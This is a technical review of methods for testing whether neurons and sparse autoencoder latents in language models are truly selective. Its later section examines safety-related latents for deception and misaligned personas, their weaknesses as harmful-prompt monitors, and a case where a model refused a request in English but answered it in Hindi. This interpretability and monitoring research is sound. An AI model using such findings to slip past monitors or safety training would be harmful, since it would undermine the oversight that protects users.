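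Graded scores don't determine how many neurons to label. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) first removes neurons with weak activity and then takes the 1 to 5 percent with the lowest LAPE. The overlap method also uses a percentile cutoff. Such a cutoff selects about the same number of neurons from any model, even one in which no neuron has a real preference, so the number selected is not evidence of specialization.

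A null model shows how extreme the scores become by chance. Researchers can build one by assigning the texts to languages at random, recalculating every score and repeating this many times. They should reassign whole texts, not single tokens, because the tokens in a text are related. Testing an untrained network shows how much of the result depends on training. Dravid and colleagues ran both kinds of check on neurons shared between models, using untrained networks and deliberately mismatched inputs, and neither reproduced the growth in shared neurons that they had found. For language neurons, an untrained network might well show some preferences, because texts in different scripts contain different tokens.

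Testing with the same number of texts in each language prevents the false preference for English in the example above. If the score counts tokens, each language also needs the same number of tokens. If one language has less text, researchers can draw repeated random samples from the others to match its size.

Finally, researchers can show how the labels change as they add languages, averaging over many random selections of languages. Suppose 5 percent of neurons each respond to one of 20 languages and to nothing else, with the same number for each language. Researchers would find 1.25 percent of all neurons this way with 5 languages, 2.5 percent with 10, and 5 percent with 20. Among the unselective neurons with a q of 0.2, the percentage labeled as language neurons falls from 41 to 27 to 6.

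A rising curve isn't enough by itself, because unselective neurons that are rarely active also produce one. With a q of 0.01, the percentage labeled specific rises from 5 to 9 to 17. A second curve, with more texts per language, can separate the unselective neurons from truly specific ones. If any activity counts, an unselective neuron will eventually be active in other languages too and lose its label, while a truly specific one will keep it.

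## SAE latents in language models: density, precision and recall

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favors responses with few active latents, which pushes the neuroscientists' selectivity scores so close to their maximum that they are little help in identifying what a latent responds to. Comparing a latent's activity with a named property of the text gives more useful evidence, as does running the same tests on untrained models, retrained SAEs and artificial data.

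### Scores close to their maximum

For an on-off latent, the Treves-Rolls ratio a equals the firing density p, so S is almost exactly 1 − p on a large set of tokens.

| Firing density | Active tokens per million | S | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.99 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.999 | 995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.9999 | 9,995 |

The last two latents differ tenfold in density, but both have an S of 1.00 to two decimal places. Kurtosis separates them, but only because it also depends on density. A latent that activated at random on one token in a thousand would get the same scores as an equally rare latent that responded to a single topic.

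Population sparseness is even less informative, because researchers often choose it before training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the TopK activation function, which keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. If k is 64 and the dictionary has 65,536 latents, a can't exceed 64/65,536 for any row, however unequal the active entries are, so S always lies between 0.999 and 1. An SAE with random weights would score in the same range as a trained one. The choice of k also fixes the average density, at about 0.1 percent. In SAEs with a sparsity penalty, researchers control the number of active latents less directly, by setting the strength of the penalty.

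Sparse and accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could have a latent for every possible input and reconstruct each input perfectly with one active latent. Those latents would reveal no structure in the model. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) similarly concludes that if an SAE with a penalty has unlimited latents, giving each data point its own latent is one of the best solutions.

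A constant number of active latents may also misrepresent the model. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many dimensions a language model's activations occupy at each position in a text, and found that the number rises steadily as the text goes on. Up to 80 percent of the variation in a token's activations could be predicted from the previous 500 tokens. Standard SAEs, however, treat each token separately and assume that about the same number of latents is enough for each.

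### Density, strength and overlap

Density is more informative on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were "dead" (never active on 100 million examples), and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. On a linear scale, these latents would be indistinguishable from the many that are active on one token in a thousand. The share of dead latents can be much higher in larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent were dead when they took no countermeasures, and reduced the figure to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

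Density also determines how much text a test needs. A latent with a density of one in a million will be active on only about two tokens in a sample of 2 million, far too few to measure its precision.

The strength of the activations is a separate matter. For a latent with density p,

a = p × (mean activation when active)² / (mean squared activation when active)

The second factor is 1 if the latent responds equally strongly whenever it is active, and falls as its activations become more unequal. Suppose one latent is active on 0.1 percent of tokens, always at the same strength. Another is active on 1 percent, mostly weakly but occasionally very strongly, so its second factor is 0.1. Both have an S of 0.999, although the second is active ten times as often. Researchers can distinguish such latents by reporting the density and the distribution of activations separately. They can then check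 whether a latent responds to different things when it is weakly and strongly active.

The third useful measure is the correlation between the population's responses to different tokens, which neuroscientists use to detect pseudosparseness. If the same 64 latents were active at the same strengths on every token, population sparseness would still be at least 0.999, but the correlation would be 1. If each token activated a random 64 of the 65,536 latents, two tokens would have an average of 1/16 of an active latent in common, and the correlation would be near 0.

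Random sets of latents also have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't show that the active sets reflect meaning. Researchers also need to check that similar texts activate similar sets. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this by changing the meaning of texts in controlled ways and comparing the active latents before and after. Changes in the active sets did not match how much the meaning had changed for a human reader. Lubana and colleagues offer a possible reason. If the activations vary along more dimensions than the SAE has active latents, even an accurate SAE must sometimes use different latents for nearly identical activations.

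### Testing a latent for Arabic script

*Towards Monosemanticity* is an early example of how to test a latent's label. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to text in Arabic script, which is used for Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. They chose it partly because the category is easy to define. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, assigns the script its own blocks, so a program can score how likely any token is to be in Arabic script.

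Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active (the latent's precision). Precision rose from 25 percent when the latent was barely active to 98 percent when its activation was above 5. Even among the weakest activations, Arabic script was about 190 times as common as in the training text. But a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would have greatly overestimated the precision of the weak ones.

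Bricken and colleagues call this property "specificity". In medicine, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative, which here is the share of tokens outside the script on which the latent is inactive. If the test text contained the same 0.13 percent of Arabic script, the latent could have been active on at most 0.16 percent of all tokens, since 81 percent of its active tokens were in the script. Its medical specificity would then be at least 99.97 percent. But medical specificity is nearly as uninformative as S for rare categories, because a latent that was active on a random 0.13 percent of tokens would still score 99.87 percent, with a precision of only 0.13 percent.

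The paper gives no direct figure for recall, which it calls "sensitivity", but reports a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activity and the program's score over 40 million tokens. If the program's score is either yes or no, and the category is this rare, the square of the correlation is very nearly a lower limit on recall, so the latent must have been active on at least about 55 percent of the tokens in Arabic script.

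Some of the gaps had an identifiable cause. In a random sample, the main latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent was active in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens, and the main latent responded only to the second, while a different latent responded to the first. The main latent's recall would therefore be higher if researchers counted characters or passages instead of tokens.

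Errors in the definition of the category affect these figures too. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, the program counted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the sampled disagreements, the latent had responded to a real DNA sequence that the program missed because it contained a space or punctuation. For a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, the correlation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mainly to the program, which also counted other kinds of code that have their own latents.

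To test whether the model uses the Arabic-script latent, the researchers removed the latent's contribution, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. No single neuron had a similar role, and the neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script latent. Together, these results support the label much better than a list of top examples could.

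However, Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these latents because they were easy to test. To see how typical these latents were, one of the researchers rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, with scores above 8 meaning that a unit was quite interpretable. Stronger activations fitted the descriptions better, as they had for Arabic script.

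Papers also differ in how they define precision and recall. Some score the latent as a detector of a concept, while Gao and colleagues score the description as a predictor of the latent, which swaps the two terms. Their example is a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which someone might propose the description "stop". The description covers all the unit's activations, so its recall is high, but it also covers many cases where the unit is inactive, so its precision is low. If the unit is instead scored as a detector of the word "stop", it has high precision and low recall.

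### Missing texts like the top examples

High precision can coexist with low recall, as AlexNet's butterfly unit showed. To measure recall for thousands of latents, researchers need a way to find texts that ought to activate each one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write them:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activated the latent, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled from the rest in proportion to strength.
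2. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, without any description of the latent, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They counted how many of the new texts activated the latent.

Leaving out the description removes one source of error, because a text written from a bad description could fail to activate even a reliable latent.

They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. Of the 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6 percent) responded to at most half of the ten new texts, and 23 (2 percent) responded to at most a fifth, so most interpretable latents did well. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of each latent's recall, but chance alone can't explain the 82 low scores. If every latent had a true recall of 0.86, about the average for SAEs of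 this size, only about ten would be expected to score 0.5 or lower.

Human raters checked that flaws in the generated texts did not explain the failures. Without knowing which texts were which, they judged 79 percent of 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it.

Average recall fell as the dictionaries grew. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven designs. At a given size, SAEs with more active latents per token had higher recall.

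These averages cover only latents that activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still activate on at least 90 percent of the shortened passages. These criteria excluded 51 percent of latents at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger one, leaving fairly common latents that don't need much context. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often the latents were active, but nobody knows how the excluded latents would have scored.

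The score also measures recall only for texts like those that already activate the latent. Suppose a latent responds to watermelons in recipes but not in farming reports. The generated texts would all be recipes, so the latent could score 1 even though it would miss many texts about watermelons. A high score therefore supports a description of the examples, but not necessarily a shorter, broader label.

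TopK can lower recall because whether a latent stays active depends on how strongly other latents activate. If an SAE keeps the 64 strongest activations, a latent that ranks 64th on one version of a sentence stays active. If rewording the sentence strengthens another latent, the first can drop to 65th and be set to zero, even if its own activation before the cutoff hasn't changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested TopK SAEs on paraphrases and found that these failures were concentrated among rare latents. A latent's distance from the cutoff helped predict whether it would fail.

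### Absorption

Another cause of low recall is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, with a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, activating both latents is redundant. The SAE can add the first-letter information to the direction of the "short" latent and leave the general latent inactive for that word.

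The training penalty favors this solution. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the rest of the word. Two latents, one for each direction, would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent that points along the sum needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the same vector. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it limits the number of active latents, so using one instead of two allows another to be active.

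Absorption lowers the general latent's recall but not its precision. The latent still responds only to words that start with S, so its active examples show no errors. Karvonen and colleagues describe how such a latent might be active on 95 percent of these words and miss an arbitrary 5 percent.

To find the missing cases, they train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict a word's first letter from the model's activations. They identify the latent, or the few latents, that best predict the letter, then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but these latents miss. A case counts as absorption if another latent is active and supplies enough of the information that the probe uses.

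*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent responds to seven of ten words that start with S and other latents cover the remaining three. The main latent's recall is 70 percent, the absorption score is 30 percent, and the recall of the whole group of latents is 100 percent. Researchers who only want to detect the category could use the whole group, but they would first have to find every latent in it.

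Dorrell shows why absorption is hard to avoid in SAEs with a penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when one other latent is also active. A "labrador" latent would break this rule if a "dog" latent responded to all dogs. The rule holds if the "dog" latent stays inactive for labradors, or if the dictionary has a separate latent for each breed. Either way, the lack of a general dog latent is not evidence that the model has no general representation of dogs.

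Dorrell checked this rule in an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations on web pages. None of about 14 million pairs of latents broke it on the same kind of text, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responded to French loan words in English text, where it was rarely active, but was widely active on French Wikipedia. Its density and precision on English web pages would be a poor guide to its behavior on French Wikipedia.

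Absorption got worse as SAEs got larger in most of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE. Its training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, which encourages the SAE to keep general latents. But Tian and colleagues found that recall fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs too, so absorption, at least as measured with first letters, is unlikely to be the only reason for the decline.

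### Dense latents

Some latents are active too often to fit the idea of a rare, specific feature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens and sometimes on as many as half. Dense latents raise the correlation between the population responses to different tokens, because many tokens activate the same ones. If each token activated 64 latents equally, and 16 of them were the same for every token, the correlation would be about 0.25, while population sparseness would stay above 0.999.

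Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training, as researchers had suspected, in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the dense latents' directions from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents formed as before. This is strong evidence that the model's own activations contain signals that are nearly always present, although it doesn't show that each dense latent represents one of them cleanly.

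Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Dorrell showed mathematically that the optimal SAE for a single quantity uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposite pair otherwise. Scoring the latents in a pair separately makes each look selective, although together they represent one graded signal.

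Sun and colleagues identified what several kinds of dense latent do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. This information is useful at every token, since predicting the period requires information about how long the sentence has been going on. Others promote words that start with a particular letter. One pair affects how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens, and removing it made the predictions more concentrated. These latents would score low on lifetime sparseness, yet they carry information the model uses.

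Other pairs seem to change their meaning from text to text, so a fixed label would be wrong for their latents even if it fitted one text well. In one passage, the two latents of a pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same two appeared to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other and had a second model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages.

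Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. High density is therefore a reason to examine a latent more closely, but not to discard it.

### SAEs on untrained models

Even a precise latent may reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. A network with random weights provides a check on this, as it does for language neurons.

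In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts had activated the latent. These judgments often scored about as high for the randomized networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a further control that replaced each input token with new random numbers every time it appeared.

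Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomized models it was generally lower and did not increase, so many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that responds to every instance of the word "file" and to nothing else has perfect precision and recall, but a network can produce one without any training.

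Bricken and colleagues had found something similar after shuffling the weights of their small model. Many latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The Arabic-script latent passes this test better than most, because it responds to many tokens that have only their script in common.

Other measures do separate trained from random networks. Karvonen and colleagues report significantly higher scores for a trained Pythia model with a billion parameters than for a random version on nearly all of their tests. Several of these tests depend on information that the model has to learn, such as a person's profession in a short biography. Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models need care because they designed most of the tests to compare SAEs on one model. An easily described latent therefore seems to be weak evidence of learning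 unless the description covers something more abstract than a word.

### SAEs with new seeds

A second control is to train two SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds, so that they start from different weights. If SAEs reveal the model's own features, both should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity of their directions, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, where 1 means an identical direction. By this measure, 42 percent of latents were shared for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and 30 percent for SAEs with 131,000 latents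 on Llama 3 8B.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were compared. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur. Overlap between runs was higher with longer training and smaller dictionaries, and higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

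An unshared latent can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, yet its partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. The two SAEs may both describe the same activations accurately but divide them up differently, in which case the number of latents for a topic depends on the seed as well as the model.

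Bricken and colleagues found a match for the Arabic-script latent in a test that was harder in one respect, because they retrained the language model as well as the SAE. They also compared activity instead of directions, which is closer to measuring selectivity. Two latents could respond to nearly the same tokens but have a cosine similarity below 0.7, so Paulo and Belrose would not count them as shared. However, Bricken and colleagues report matches for a handful of chosen latents, while the figures of 30 and 42 percent cover whole dictionaries.

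### Data with known features

Nobody knows all the features in a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a data set with 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time, and some features are active much more often than others. Many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, just as something can be a dog only if it is an animal. Some features also tend to be active together.

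The researchers trained SAEs of several designs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached an F1 score of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not fully isolate.

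Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of active latents between 15 and 45. Increasing it raised recall and lowered precision. With so few active, population sparseness stayed at about 0.99 or higher, but the quality of the latents varied considerably. The design with the most accurate reconstruction used accidental overlaps between feature directions and was among the worst at isolating features.

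The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, since the probes were trained with labels and tested only on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs also had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes them more likely to combine several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. The test is easy in another respect, because every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, while features in a language model may have a more complicated form.

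Results also depend on how researchers build the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a simpler set with 3,200 features. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them, but three other designs recovered almost none, although they reconstructed the data well. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so the SAEs mostly missed the rare features, whose on-off responses have the highest lifetime sparseness.

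## Safety-related features: testing claims of specialization

Researchers could check the Arabic-script latent on millions of tokens because a program can recognize Arabic script. Latents labeled as representing deception, flattery or criminal intent are much harder to check, because no program can recognize these as reliably. Errors in these labels also matter more, because developers hope to use such latents to detect harmful requests and change how models behave.

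### What researchers have claimed

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They reported latents related to lying and deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), security flaws in code, bias, and dangerous or criminal content. They illustrated each latent with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most.

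Templeton and colleagues measured precision on four latents with simpler labels, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the label fitted the text at about 1,000 activations of each latent, drawn from the SAE's training text. The text fitted the label very well where the activation was strong, and less well where it was weak. The test left out texts that didn't activate the latent, so it had no comparison set, and Templeton and colleagues say recall was harder to measure. They also warn against reading too much into the existence of safety-related latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

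In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported "misaligned persona" latents in GPT-4o. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This training made a small number of latents for traits such as toxicity and sarcasm more active in general.

A partial replication used two smaller open models, from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers trained each model on bad medical advice, then gave the original and retrained versions the same medical questions. They ranked 131,072 latents by how closely each latent's direction matched the average change in the model's activations, and from the top 200 they picked ten that seemed related to misbehavior. These latents became more active after training on bad advice than after training on good advice. To the researchers'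 surprise, good advice also strengthened many of them, so part of the increase may come from retraining of any kind.

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence or terror in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They tested latents on 10,000 pairs of texts, in which one text contains a concept and the other is a language model's rewrite that removes the concept and changes as little else as possible. They kept a latent if its precision was above 0.75 and its recall above 0.2. Language models then wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which parts of other texts would activate the latent. Even with the best of three models writing the descriptions, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.33, so a typical description explains only about a tenth of the variation.

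The number of safety-related latents also depends on the SAE. Weng and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, varying how many latents were active per token. They found 366 safety-related latents with 20 active, 1,160 with 200 and none with 2,000. The count therefore doesn't measure how much of the model is devoted to safety-related subjects.

### Labels from short descriptions

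Two other projects used a language model to select safety-related latents from short, automatically generated descriptions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, first kept the latents whose mean activation differed most between safe and unsafe responses. They then had a small Qwen model classify each latent as related to AI safety or not, based on its description. The model's instructions covered privacy, bias and moral judgment as well as harmful content, and one selected latent is described as "Governance and ethics in research". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions can create an "illusion of interpretability", with high recall and poor precision.

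Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, provide figures that make it possible to compare descriptions with activity. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model read 129,130 descriptions and labeled 11,470 latents (9 percent) as safety-related. Separately, the researchers measured the share of prompts that activated each latent in TRIDENT-Edge, a set of harmful prompts, and in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They scored each latent by the difference in log-odds:

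score = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of harmful prompts that activate the latent, and p₂ is the share of general prompts that do. A small added constant keeps the logarithms finite. Any latent with a score above zero counted as safety-related. There were 54,390 of these, or 70 percent of the latents that the harmful prompts activated.

Only 14 percent of these 54,390 latents also had a safety-related description, compared with 11 percent of all the latents that the harmful prompts activated. A positive score is therefore very weak evidence that a latent's description concerns safety.

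The top of the ranking looks much better. Li and colleagues judged 40 of the 50 highest-scoring latents to be safety-related, including latents for biological weapons, torture and self-harm. However, the exact scores are not very informative. A score of 13.4, near the bottom of this group, means the odds differ by a factor of more than 600,000. Alpaca has only about 52,000 prompts, so these latents were probably inactive on all of them, which would make their scores depend heavily on the added constant.

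### Latents that pass by chance

A search through a large dictionary will turn up some latents that look selective by chance. Suppose a researcher wants a latent that is active on five harmful prompts and inactive on five harmless ones. A latent that is active at random on half of all prompts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, or (1/2)¹⁰. Among 100,000 such latents, about 98 will pass. If the researcher also accepts latents that are active only on the harmless prompts, the number rises to about 195.

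Even a sparse latent can be active on half of all prompts, because researchers often count a latent as active on a prompt if any token activates it. If a latent has a 1 percent chance of being active on each token, independent of the other tokens, it will be active at least once in half of all 69-token prompts.

The table shows how many of the 100,000 random latents would pass with more prompts, half of them harmful, and with a less strict criterion.

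| Prompts | Latents with no errors | Latents with at most 10 percent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 1,074 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

Testing the selected latents on new prompts shows which ones passed by luck. The 98 latents will classify half of the new prompts correctly on average, and there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them will separate another five harmful prompts from another five harmless ones. This test works only if the new prompts were not used to choose the latent, its threshold or the layer of the model.

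New prompts from the same sources don't remove systematic differences between those sources. If all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, a latent that responds to the style of the first collection will pass the test every time. In *LLMSymGuard*, for example, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) began every harmful prompt in their training set with the same phrase about a hypothetical scenario. One latent's strongest activations were all on the word "here" in that phrase. They correctly classified the latent as junk, but it could have looked like an excellent detector of harm in a comparison with harmless prompts that lacked the phrase.

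Wang and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover the directions related to safety almost perfectly, assuming that unrelated features don't differ at all between safe and unsafe responses. In practice, these responses also differ in length, vocabulary and tone, so latents that respond to those differences would be selected as well.

### When harmful prompts are rare

A latent can pass on new prompts and still be a poor alarm, because most tests contain far more harmful prompts than ordinary use does. If b is the share of prompts that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless prompts that cause false alarms, then

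precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this formula to a detector with 90 percent recall and 1 percent false alarms.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful prompts flagged per million prompts | Harmless prompts flagged per million prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| One in a hundred | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| One in a thousand | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

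To reach a precision of 50 percent when one prompt in a thousand is harmful, this detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09 percent. Even with no false alarms, a researcher would need to test about 3,300 harmless prompts to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.09 percent.

*Safe-SAIL* applies its cutoffs to a test in which half the texts contain the concept and half are rewrites without it. A latent that barely passed would be active on 20 percent of the texts with the concept and 6.7 percent of the rewrites, which gives a precision of 75 percent. If only one text in a thousand contained the concept, and the others activated the latent as often as the rewrites did, its precision would be 0.3 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because ordinary texts resemble the concept texts less than the rewrites do. But a precision of 75 percent on balanced pairs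 doesn't show that most of a latent's activations in ordinary use are on texts in its named category.

Base rates can also reverse a ranking of detectors. Aswal and Hudelot built several rules, each of which blocks a prompt when enough of its latents are highly active. Their best rule blocked 78.8 percent of harmful prompts and 21.6 percent of harmless ones. Llama Guard, a separate model trained to recognize unsafe content, blocked 39.2 percent of harmful prompts and none of the 250 harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot rank detectors by the difference between the two percentages, which favors their rule over Llama Guard.

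If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, however, the latents' precision, the share of their alarms that are correct, is only 0.4 percent. Llama Guard raised no false alarms in 250 prompts, so its false alarm rate is probably below 1.2 percent, which would give it a precision of at least 3 percent. But it would miss more harmful prompts than the latents would.

One way to avoid the problem is to sample a latent's activations from ordinary text, as Templeton and colleagues did for their four simple latents. The precision then reflects how common the category is in that text. For a monitor, the sample should come from the kind of traffic the monitor will receive.

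### Choosing comparison prompts

Comparison prompts determine which explanations a test can rule out. The table gives invented examples for a latent labeled "deception".

| Comparison text | Example | What the latent's response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text on the same topic | Advice on spotting a fake invoice | If active, it responds to the subject of fraud and not only to attempts at fraud |
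| Fiction | A spy in a novel gives a false name | If active, it responds to descriptions of lying, even imaginary lies |
| Quotation | A court report includes a swindler's letter | If active, it doesn't distinguish committing fraud from reporting it |
| Negation | "The company did not mislead investors" | If active, it may respond to words such as "mislead" |
| Another language | A fraudulent letter in Hindi | If inactive, the label is too broad |
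| Ordinary traffic | Recipes, homework and computer code | If active, it will cause false alarms in everyday use |

A latent that activates on a spy novel may represent deception as a subject, but it can't serve as evidence that a user or the model is lying. To test the stronger claim that a latent tracks the model's own deception, the comparison should include honest mistakes, in which the model says something false but has no information to the contrary. Without them, a latent that tracks false statements in general could appear to track deception.

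The pairs in *Safe-SAIL* control for topic and wording unusually well, but they mostly test whether a text mentions a concept rather than whether it is harmful. One text in the "terror" category describes a shooting game in which terrorist organizations have taken over a military camp. Its rewrite replaces them with "enemy forces". Both texts are harmless, and a latent for the word "terrorist" would separate them. Another pair consists of requests for a programming question from the point of view of a member of a religious group. The version that counts as containing a "cult" names the Almighty God Church, and the rewrite makes the person a Baptist.

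A general collection such as Alpaca leaves many more differences uncontrolled. Ten of the 50 highest-scoring latents in Li's list are generic, including latents for pedicures, online anime communities, and roles in academia. Li and colleagues explain that harmful prompts often involve academic role-playing, and Alpaca contains too little of it to cancel it out. The other 40 latents passed as safety-related, but some have descriptions such as women's health and reproductive rights, or electoral processes. These subjects may be common in harmful prompts, but most texts about them are harmless.

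The replication of the persona experiment found a latent whose top examples included jailbreak prompts, meant to get around a model's safety training, that told the assistant to do the opposite of what it normally does. On other texts, the latent responded more generally to opposites and antonyms. If the test had included only harmful prompts, "reversing the assistant's values" would have seemed a good description of the latent.

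Testing a latent in other languages can show that its recall is lower than it seems. Weng and colleagues gave their model a request involving the sexual exploitation of a child, once in English and once in Hindi. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. The activation of one latent for sexual exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.62 in English to 0 in Hindi, and that of another fell from 0.47 to 0.18. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi. But the latents may have missed a representation the model does have, and one request per language isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

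Researchers gave the model the addresses of 20 pornographic websites, asked what each site was for, and recorded three latents associated with adult sites. The latents were hardly active for OnlyFans, although the model consistently identified it as an adult site. An inactive latent is therefore not evidence that the model has failed to identify the content.

### One latent, several kinds of harm

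Labels for particular kinds of harm, like those for particular languages, have the problem that they depend on how the researcher divides the categories. Aswal and Hudelot trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the first layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. They classified 134 of the latents as "rich", meaning that these latents responded to meaningful words. They assigned a latent to a harm category if any of the prompts that produced its ten strongest activations belonged to that category.

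| Category | Rich latents in the category |
|---|---|
| Dangerous or illegal activities | 131 of 134 |
| Discrimination or hate speech | 87 |
| Data security or privacy | 74 |
| False or misleading information | 70 |
| Risks to users, including their mental health | 34 |
| No category | 27 |

Every rich latent belonged to more than one category, and on average each belonged to 3.2 categories. Aswal and Hudelot take this as evidence that the latents respond to several unrelated concepts, though they point out that the illegal-activities category covers an especially large number of the original labels.

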